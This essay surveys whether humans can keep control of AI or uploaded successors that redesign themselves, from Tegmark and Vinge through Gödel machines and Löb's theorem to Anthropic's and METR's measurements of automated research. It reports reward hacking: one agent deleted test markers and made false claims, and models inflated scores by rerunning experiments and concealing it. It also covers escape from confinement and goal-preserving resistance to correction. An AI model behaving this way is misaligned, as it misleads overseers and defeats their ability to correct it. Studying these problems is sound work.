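# Human control over post-biological successors that can redesign themselves

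## What a self-redesigning successor is and what controlling it would mean

A post-biological successor is an intelligent entity that humans build, or that some of them become, which does not depend on a living body and could replace humanity as the most capable agent on Earth. It might be an artificial intelligence (AI) system or a digital version of a human mind. It would be hard to govern because it could redesign its own goals, hardware and physical form, whereas laws, wages, prisons and off switches work on people or machines that stay roughly as they are. Writers have asked since the 1860s whether humans could keep control over successors that can change themselves, and current proposals range from technical safeguards and treaties to giving the successors a share in government.

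### Three stages of life

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark classifies living things by how much of their own hardware and software they can design. He defines life broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. An organism's hardware is its body, and its software is everything it uses to process what it senses and decide what to do. His discussion also appeared in Scientific American as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*

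Bacteria belong to Life 1.0. Many of them have a sugar sensor and swim with propeller-like flagella. If the sugar reading has dropped over the last couple of seconds, they reverse the flagella and change direction. They inherit this rule in their DNA, along with the plans for the sensor and the flagella, rather than learning it. The rule evolved, so bacteria can change their behaviour only over many generations.

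Humans are Life 2.0. Evolution still supplies the body, but people acquire most of their software after birth, by learning, and they choose some of it, such as whether to study French or Spanish. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses hold roughly 100 terabytes of information and their DNA about one gigabyte, so an adult's knowledge could not have been encoded in their DNA. Learning can also change behavior quickly, as when a girl finds out that she has a peanut allergy and immediately stops eating peanuts.

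Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well as its software. If such a machine reasoned too slowly about chemistry, it could write itself a better program, then design a faster chip and move onto it. The borders between the stages are fuzzy. Tegmark would class mice as 1.1 and allows that people with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as 2.1.

In his review *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Tegmark says little about redesigning hardware. Hanson reads the core of the book as a scenario in which AI systems very quickly redesign their own software. In the book's opening story, a small team's system rewrites itself four times within five hours, becomes superhuman at programming AI, and takes over the world some months later with its makers still in charge of it. Hanson doubts that any simple design could improve so fast on modest data and hardware, because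 related systems have not usually behaved that way.

His complaint about hardware matters for control whether or not he is right about speed. If a system rewrites its programs but runs on chips that people make and power, those people have a means of controlling it that they would lose if it made its own chips. Tegmark's "software" also covers both skills and goals, which differ in practice. People can decide to learn French, but they cannot decide to stop feeling hunger or fear, and a good deal of law and economics relies on that limit.

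### Routes to a successor

AI is the route furthest along, with systems that already rewrite parts of their own code or help build the next model. A second route is uploading, or copying the structure of a particular human brain into a computer. *After Life*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), describes how this might be done. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models that layer. The patient presses a button to switch between the living tissue and the simulation. If nothing feels different, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next layer, continuing until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a machine.

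Humans might also alter themselves step by step. Moravec dismissed genetic engineering because its products would still consist of protein and slow neurons; he called an engineered superhuman "a second-rate kind of robot". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) saw more promise in linking people ever more closely to computers. He thought this was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved.

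The routes raise different problems for anyone drafting rules. An upload starts out with a particular person's memories, and perhaps with that person's claims to property and a vote. Someone who replaces their body and brain piece by piece doesn't become post-biological on any particular day, so a law that treated humans and successors differently would have to choose the point in that person's life when their status changes. These ideas are still current. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, recounts a Silicon Valley dinner at which, by one guest's paraphrase, the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically, and that they could upload themselves instead.

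### What earlier writers expected

Most early writers on such successors expected humans to lose control but disagreed about how much this would harm people. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler wrote that humans were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat humans kindly because they would need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them, yet he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

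In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined humanity splitting in two. Scientists would rebuild their bodies and leave for space, and everyone else would notice too late to act. Earth might become a "human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know they were in one.

The mathematician I. J. Good thought control was possible if people planned for it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wanted machines to have the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed a single machine "under the control of the United Nations" and guessed that it would arrive in 1978. By 1965 he had added that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vinge later quoted.

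Moravec wrote in 1988 of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and offered uploading as a way to join the progeny. Vinge foresaw a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make machines less able, so competitors would build unrestricted ones.

### What control means, and whose it is

Discussions of "losing control" of AI seldom define what people would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. This excludes outcomes that depend on luck, such as a lottery win, and outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

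Control in this sense has four requirements:

- The person or group must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Speed is part of it: a heating system must produce enough heat and also react about as fast as the weather changes.
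- The parts of the system, including any people or AI systems inside it, must have goals that fit the overall one.

On this account, humans can keep control of what they care about without commanding every AI system. They can also lose that control without any AI system gaining it, for example if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court.

Human control over a successor is the lasting ability of humans to set goals, see what the successor is doing, and stop or reverse it. The ability to change goals later deserves the most attention. A successor might supply food, housing and medicine so dependably that people achieved nearly everything they now want, but they would still have lost control if they could not change the goals it served or find out what it was doing on their behalf.

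That leaves open which humans have control. Chin and colleagues hold that control always belongs to somebody in particular, at some level, and they distinguish between individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and states, and humanity as a whole. An operator may be able to read a system's logs and halt it while the government knows nothing about it. A state may control every operator on its territory and use the successor against its neighbours or its own citizens, whose consent it would need less with the successor's help.

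Unlike the operators and the states, humanity as a whole has no seat of authority, no agreed list of objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. It sometimes acts as if it had such a loop, as when people detected the thinning of the ozone layer, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer began to recover. But the ozone problem did not redesign itself during the negotiations, as a successor could. Good's United Nations machine was an attempt to give humanity a seat of authority, and it would have left the operators and the states with less authority.

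### Three abilities that defeat familiar controls

Moravec's upload can edit its own goals, change its hardware and copy itself. An AI system that was capable enough could in principle do the same. These three abilities are a useful test for any proposed form of control, because most existing forms depend on the controlled party lacking them.

A successor that can redesign itself could edit its own goals. Moravec gives an example that seems harmless, in which a mind that has been sped up a thousandfold would find ordinary life tedious, so one of its first changes would be to delay the onset of boredom. But the same ability could make a safety test obsolete. Suppose a regulator tests an AI system for a year, finds that it always defers to its operators, and licenses it to run a power grid. If the system then rewrites the goal that made it defer, the test no longer shows how it will behave.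 Tegmark conceded, in a passage that Hanson quotes in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, that nobody yet knew how to build a self-improving AI certain to keep human-friendly goals, or whether it was even possible. A successor might leave its goals alone, but the regulator would be relying on it to choose to do so.

A successor that changes its hardware defeats controls that depend on knowing where it is and how fast it runs. An inspector can count the chips in a company's data centre, but that count will miss a successor that has designed a new kind of processor and moved onto it. The successor may also think much faster than its supervisors. At Moravec's thousandfold speed, an upload would experience a one-minute wait for an official's approval as nearly 17 hours.

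Vinge imagined a prisoner that thinks a million times faster than its jailers. He argued that confinement could not work because the prisoner would have years of its own time to think up "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. The argument is strong if the jailers want advice and weaker if they accept none, but jailers who accept none would have little reason to keep such a prisoner.

A successor that can copy itself is hard to switch off, because shutting down one computer stops only one copy. Moravec thought that enough widely scattered copies would make permanent death highly unlikely. Conversely, humans have leverage if they control how the machines reproduce. At the climax of Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which brought the word "robot" into English, humans besieged in a robot factory realise that their only bargaining chip is the document with the formula for making more robots.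 *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) reviewed writing on self-reproducing machines from the 1860s to the 1950s and found that only Čapek engaged much with the idea that humans might control the machines' reproduction. Copying also makes errors in the other two abilities harder to correct, because a machine with a badly edited goal can pass that fault on to its copies.

### From human control to replacement

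*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve futures that Tegmark sketches in *Life 3.0*. In "Enslaved God", humans confine a superintelligence, an intellect far more capable than any human in almost every field, and use it to produce enormous wealth and new technology. Whether that turns out well depends on the humans who control it. In "1984", a surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently prevents superintelligence. Humans remain in charge, but most individuals have very little control over anything.

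Other scenarios fall in between. In "Gatekeeper", people build one superintelligence to prevent the creation of another, and it otherwise interferes as little as it can. Technological progress stalls permanently, even if later generations would prefer otherwise. The AI in "Protector God" maximises human happiness while preserving people's feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. They have still lost control, because they can't see what the AI is doing or stop it. Bernal's zoo was the same arrangement with altered humans as the keepers. In Tegmark's "Zookeeper", however, people know they have lost control and lament it.

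In two of Tegmark's scenarios, AI replaces humans. In "Conquerors", it gets rid of them because it sees them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. In "Descendants", it gives them a graceful exit, and they come to see the machines as their worthy children. Tegmark finds the two scenarios remarkably similar, since they differ only in how the last human generations fare. He worries that the machines in "Descendants" might only pretend to share human values until the humans are gone. Hanson replied that his own children have never proved their loyalty to his values either.

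The comparison with human children is a fair argument against demanding guarantees from the next generation, but it is weaker than it looks because human children inherit roughly human wants and cannot delete them. Successionists, who hold that AI should succeed humanity even at the expense of human interests, would deliberately accept some version of this ending.

Which of these futures are open to humans depends first on whether they can keep control of a successor at all once it can edit its goals, change its hardware and copy itself. If they can, even for a while, the next question is what arrangement would sustain that control and who would hold it. The last question is whether successors should share in governing the society that made them, even if humans could exclude them.

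## Requiring a proof before an agent changes itself

A successor that can edit its own goals may still have reasons not to, and some researchers have tried to turn those reasons into a guarantee. In the strictest proposal, an agent may rewrite itself only after proving, from assumptions its designers wrote down, that the rewrite serves its present goals. Humans would then have to get the goals right once, at the start, instead of inspecting every later version of a mind that might be faster and cleverer than theirs.

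### Why an agent might keep its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all capable AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function scores every possible course of events, and this literature uses it to state an agent's goals exactly. If an agent that wants only to win chess games rewrote itself to care about gardening instead, it would win fewer games, so the change would be a mistake by its present goal. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions.

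Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved a version of this for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped that condition. They compared three agent designs and found that the conclusion depends on how the agent values the future.

| Agent | Goals it uses to score the future | What it assumes about its later choices | Result |
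|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have by then | Either assumption gives the same result | Rewrites its goals so that anything satisfies them |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | Self-modification won't affect them | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present ones | Self-modification will affect them | Makes only harmless changes |

One example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent types the command because no way of playing chess can beat the total from a constant score of 1. If each future step counts γ times as much as the step before, that total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Afterwards the agent may care only about stopping anyone from changing the function back. The realistic agent foresees that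 it would stop trying to win if its score were constant. It judges that future by its present goals, so it doesn't type the command.

The proof for the realistic agent assumes that its current policy, its rule for choosing actions, is the best available by its original goals. A new policy that would act worse in some situation the agent might meet would lower the expected score, so an agent that always takes the best action won't adopt it. The next policy is therefore also the best by the original goals, and the same reasoning applies to each later policy. The agent can still make rewrites that save computing time and leave its behaviour essentially unchanged.

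This result applies to an ideal agent, which optimises perfectly and knows what each modification would do. Jakub Tětek and colleagues showed in 2020 that it fails for agents with bounded rationality, whose performance can deteriorate exponentially once they can modify themselves. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the world does not react to the agent's modifications, so it does not cover some ordinary bargaining. An agent facing blackmail, for example, might serve its present goals better by visibly rewriting itself to hate giving in. Humans might use the same exception by offering a successor resources in return for a change of goals, but they would need some way to verify the change.

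Even where the theorem holds, its implications for human control are mixed. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the agent to learn better goals over time, it will prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. An agent that preserves its goals keeps the ones its designers specified, including their mistakes, and the designers lose the ability to change those goals later.

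### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, described the best-known design for an agent that checks its own rewrites. The program can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with two pieces of software running side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, which deals with the outside world. The other searches for proofs. It reasons from axioms, statements that the machine takes as given. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, these describe:

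- the hardware, for example that a processor's instruction pointer goes up by one each cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere;
- the machine's own initial software, including the proof searcher;
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be no more than a range of possibilities;
- the costs of computing and acting, and the rewards that various inputs bring;
- the utility function.

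A machine can hold a full description of itself without circularity, much as some programs can print their own source code. The search then runs as follows:

1. The searcher tries out small programs that generate proofs. It gives more time to those it initially rates as more probable, which in Schmidhuber's example are the shorter ones. These programs can extend a proof only by legal steps, so they cannot slip in a false theorem.
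2. One of them writes a candidate replacement program into memory, along with a proof about it.
3. The machine checks whether the proof ends in a statement of the form *u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*), where *u* is the expected utility by its present goals.
4. If it does, and time *t* has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

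The third step compares switching now with continuing to search. Continuing may turn up something better, so the value of not switching already includes every later candidate. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that the machine would gain nothing by waiting. The proof also has to account for all the further rewrites that the new program might make. Schmidhuber concluded that each switch is the best available, provided that the axioms are consistent.

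The machine may change its own utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better as judged by the old one. It may also rebuild its hardware. Schmidhuber imagined a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years proving that it should spend the first ten building a faster computer. If repeating one action is the only way to get reward in its environment, the machine might delete most of its own intelligence, including its proof searcher.

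Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over real improvements that it cannot prove are improvements. Schmidhuber wasn't troubled, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This underestimates people, who often adopt unproved improvements after trying them out. Still, refusing any change that lacks a proof has obvious appeal as a safety rule.

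### Why a theory cannot vouch for itself

An agent can fairly easily assess a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine. Approving a successor that will make its own decisions is much harder. An agent that could predict all those decisions would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent that is less smart has to approve them on general grounds. Researchers call this limit the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, and call reasoning within it Vingean reflection. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, presents a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

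In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. They found that a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 obstructs the most straightforward way to formalise this.

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only when it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using T. The parent can't list the successor's future actions, so it needs a general assurance that, for any action *b*, if T proves *b* is safe, then *b* is safe. This assurance seems harmless because the parent already acts on T's proofs.

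Löb's theorem applies to any theory T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. The parent wanted T to prove, for every action *b*, that if T proves *b* is safe, then *b* is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including cutting the power to a hospital. If T also proves that even one action is unsafe, it is inconsistent.

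The derivation is short. Write □P for "T proves P", and assume that T proves □P → P.

1. By a standard construction, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "□S → P". Informally, S means "if T proves me, then P".
2. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves □S → P. It can prove that it has proved S, as well, so it can combine the two and prove P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives □S → □P.
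3. With the assumption □P → P, that becomes □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S. It can therefore prove □S, and from that P.

Giving each successor a weaker theory than its parent's avoids the problem, but only for a limited number of replacements. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀'s proofs of safety are correct, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, and that successor can approve one that uses T₃. After five replacements the agent uses T₀, and the sequence has no weaker theory for its successor. A successor that started at T₁₀₀₀ and redesigned itself every hour would reach T₀ in about six weeks. Logicians can define levels above all the finite ones, but every descent from those also ends after finitely many steps. Each generation would also be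 a weaker reasoner than its parent, even though the redesign is meant to be an improvement.

The Gödel machine seems to face the same problem. It can probably prove that a faster copy of its current searcher is worth having. But to approve a new searcher whose later rewrites it can't foresee, it would need to prove that its own axioms lead only to true conclusions, which it cannot do.

### Attempted repairs

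Logicians have since found ways around the obstacle, but they have drawbacks. The *Tiling Agents* paper includes one known as Marcello's Waterfall, after Herreshoff, in which each agent approves a slightly different successor and the sequence can continue forever without falling below a chosen logical strength. *Vingean Reflection*, a write-up of open problems from a MIRI workshop, explains how this can lead to the procrastination paradox. If an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed eventually, it can prove that its successor will make sure this happens, so it leaves the job to the successor. The successor does the same, and nobody ever presses the button. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents the two problems as a dilemma. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to put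 tasks off forever.

Some repairs avoid both problems. One is a modified waterfall, but its agents can approve only altered versions of themselves, so they want to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code. Another, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself, but only for some of its goals. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. The derivation of Löb's theorem needs several specific rules about what a theory can prove about its own proofs, and the paper offers two logics of knowledge and belief to which the theorem does not apply.

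The most interesting repair for human control may be a restriction in Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), which lets the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The part that thinks could then improve itself, while the part that acts stayed fixed so that people could inspect it. People would still have to decide how far to follow the thinking part's suggestions, which is the same weakness Vinge saw in confining a machine that can give its keepers helpful advice.

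Fallenstein and Soares studied formal proofs because these were the best available model of abstract reasoning about a smarter successor, though they did not expect real agents to act entirely on proofs. Later work has moved towards probability, partly because Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is only nearly certain of its conclusions. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can profit from them without limit. A reasoner that uses this method comes to trust its own later probabilities in the limit, but there is no guarantee that a particular judgement will be sound by any given date.

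In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. They used updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. This is because every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves identically without modification and so earns the same reward. They find the result unsatisfying, since an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later version of itself.

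An agent that chooses one action at a time has to trust its later selves, and it can fail to coordinate with them. Suppose it must press a green or a red button twice, with its memory erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it would gain by rewriting itself to choose both presses together. Demski and colleagues get a tiling theorem for this agent by assuming that such coordination failures don't arise, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", and then look for weaker assumptions.

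None of this is yet a safety method for a working AI system. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes the formal results on goal preservation as conditional and applying to idealised agents. It leaves open how far such guarantees would still hold when systems built on language models revise their own improvement process.

### Is containment impossible in principle?

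Computability theory raises a broader objection. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no procedure can reliably tell whether a superintelligence will harm people. The argument relies on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the argument in 2021.

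No checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. For any program T and input I, someone could write a second program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, harms humans. The second program is harmful exactly when T stops, so a checker that was always correct would also determine whether T stops, which no procedure can do for every T. Because a superintelligence could run any program, Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that containing it is impossible too.

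*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly examines whether a verified guarantee about a system still holds after the system modifies itself. In its formal model, self-modification is any computable rule that turns one program into another.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a checker that must handle every possible program. A designer needs to check only one program, and can write it to be easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues' comparison with busy beavers shows that particular cases can be settled even though the general problem is undecidable. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the best known five-state program wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs remained unresolved.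 In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases and confirmed with a computer-checked proof that the best known program was the busy beaver.

Their definition of containment is also strict, since the control must stop a program if it would do harm and let it run otherwise. The halting problem doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that lets a program run only with a proof of safety, though such a checker would block some harmless programs. The Gödel machine already handles its own rewrites this way. The drawback is lost capability, and Vinge's point about competitors applies, since someone with a laxer checker could run what the cautious one blocked.

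Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledged that engineers verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argued that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions, because it must use a general programming language and take in the state of the world. The point about language is weak, since people can write checkable programs in a general language. Their point about the world is much stronger, because engineers can completely describe the tracks and signals a train scheduler deals with, but nobody has a comparable description of an epidemic and the people living through it.

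### What the proof leaves out

A proof of safety covers only the goals and the machine that its axioms describe. Goals are hard to write down correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues recall a story that the mathematician Norbert Wiener liked to cite, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A Gödel machine with that wish as its utility function could prove each of its rewrites correct and still bring about the son's death. Its switching rule gives humans no veto, so whoever writes the utility function makes the last human decision about the machine's goals. Some successors, such as uploads, would inherit their wants from a brain, and no one could state those wants as a formula for the proof to use.

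Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can trust copies of itself. The workshop write-up *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that sees an exact copy of itself choose an action. Even given that the copy acts only on proofs of safety, the agent can't conclude that the action is safe, because that would require proving that its own theory is sound. The same problem arises with a theorem that it wrote in a notebook a week earlier. A copy could avoid the problem by passing on the whole proof, which is usually much quicker to check than to find. But a proof that an action is safe for one copy may not hold when many copies act at once. For example, a proof that one successor can safely draw a megawatt from the power grid doesn't establish that a thousand copies can do so at the same time.

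The Gödel machine's proofs depend on axioms about how each instruction alters its memory. If the machine moves to a new kind of chip, those axioms still describe the old one. Before approving the move, it would have to prove, from axioms about physics and manufacturing, that the new chip would run its code as intended. Its designers would have had to supply the axioms for that proof before anyone knew what the chip would be.

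Even a familiar chip can behave differently from its description. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could flip bits in one row of memory just by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, an effect that appears in no list of instructions. Demski and colleagues exclude such effects by assuming that the hardware runs the software faithfully. Schmidhuber conceded that all physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine would have to work with statements that are only probably true.

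Small probabilities of error add up when a system keeps changing. If a safety gate wrongly passes 1% of dangerous changes, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 such changes gets through is over 99%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that must work indefinitely. The sum of its error rates over all future changes must be finite, so that it has some chance of never passing a dangerous change. The sum of its rates of accepting good changes must be infinite, so that improvement never stops. The paper proves that some kinds of gate cannot meet both conditions and constructs others that can.

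Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the formal proof with statistical evidence that a change improves performance on a chosen measure. Their system keeps the search for changes separate from the tests that confirm them and limits the risk of error over the whole sequence of changes. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker, and a stricter threshold also means missing more real improvements. The evidence covers only the chosen measure, so a change could pass even if it made the system less willing to accept correction. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system that rewrites itself, also uses tests instead of proofs.

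## AI systems that rewrite themselves or help build the next model

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let their coding agent rewrite itself without the proof of benefit that Schmidhuber had required, because they thought nobody could provide one in practice. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another, and only a trial would show which.

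As of December 2026, most self-redesign happens inside companies that use their current models to help train the next ones. People still decide what to train and whether to use the result, but AI does a growing share of the work between those decisions.

### A program that edits its own code

The agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and a body of Python code that gives the model its tools and tells it how to go about a task. The first version had only a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats four steps:

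1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

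Zhang and colleagues ran this loop 80 times, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the editing. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real faults in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The useful edits were ones a human engineer might have made, such as letting the agent replace a few words in a file instead of the whole file, or having it make several attempts and a model choose the best. The edits also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one 59.5%.

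Later agents seem to have been better at editing as well as at coding, since progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the edits. The archive helped too, because without it one bad edit held back every later version. Two of the versions leading to the best agent scored lower than the version before them. A machine that accepted only proven improvements would probably have rejected both, and so would not have reached the best agent.

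A test score is easier to fake than a proof. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix its own agents, which sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run. The scoring program checked the agents' logs for special markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, and kept making false claims. The researchers could trace the change because the archive records each agent's code and parentage.

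The system could not alter the language model, the tests or the rules for choosing parents, and humans ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits. Later designs loosen some of these restrictions. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. A regulator's test of that agent before release might therefore not cover the version in use an hour later.

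None of this fully edits the agent's goals, because any values it has come mostly from the frozen language model, which only a new round of training would change.

### How much AI research AI now does

Training the next model could change its goals as well as its skills, so the share of that work that AI does is a better guide to how close AI has come to redesigning itself. Anthropic said in a 2026 report, covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, had not yet happened.

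*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, provides a finer measure. It grades research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions while a person supervises. By August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

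These figures should be read with care because Claude models helped produce them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. A systematic tendency to overrate AI's contribution could therefore affect both stages, but that bias would need to have grown a great deal since February to account for the whole increase.

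According to the same release, an automatic monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of the actions that Anthropic's AI agents attempted in August. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. Human oversight of this work therefore already depends heavily on machines to choose what people review.

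METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's staff survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

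In November, after seeing far more internal data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR judged that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could speed up other AI developers.

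### Can AI make a discovery of its own?

A model can do much of the work in a laboratory without being able to come up with the next advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a direct test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. The model must invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. In the first round, the technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

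Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. Each had to think of an idea, program it, run the experiments and interpret the results. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that fell outside the rules, the figure dropped to 15%.

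Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their working notes show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

Newer models did not fully solve the task either, even though the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method from memory, without acknowledging it. Carrying out ideas therefore seems to be a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

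The evaluation covers one invention and models that their makers have since replaced, so it can't settle how near automated research is. Models have done strikingly better on narrower work. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told a US Senate subcommittee that Claude could make the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026 (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). Speed is easy to measure, so a model can try thousands of changes and time each one. It's harder to tell whether a new training method is good, and Fable 5 and Sol exploited this to make weak results look strong.

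### Designing chips

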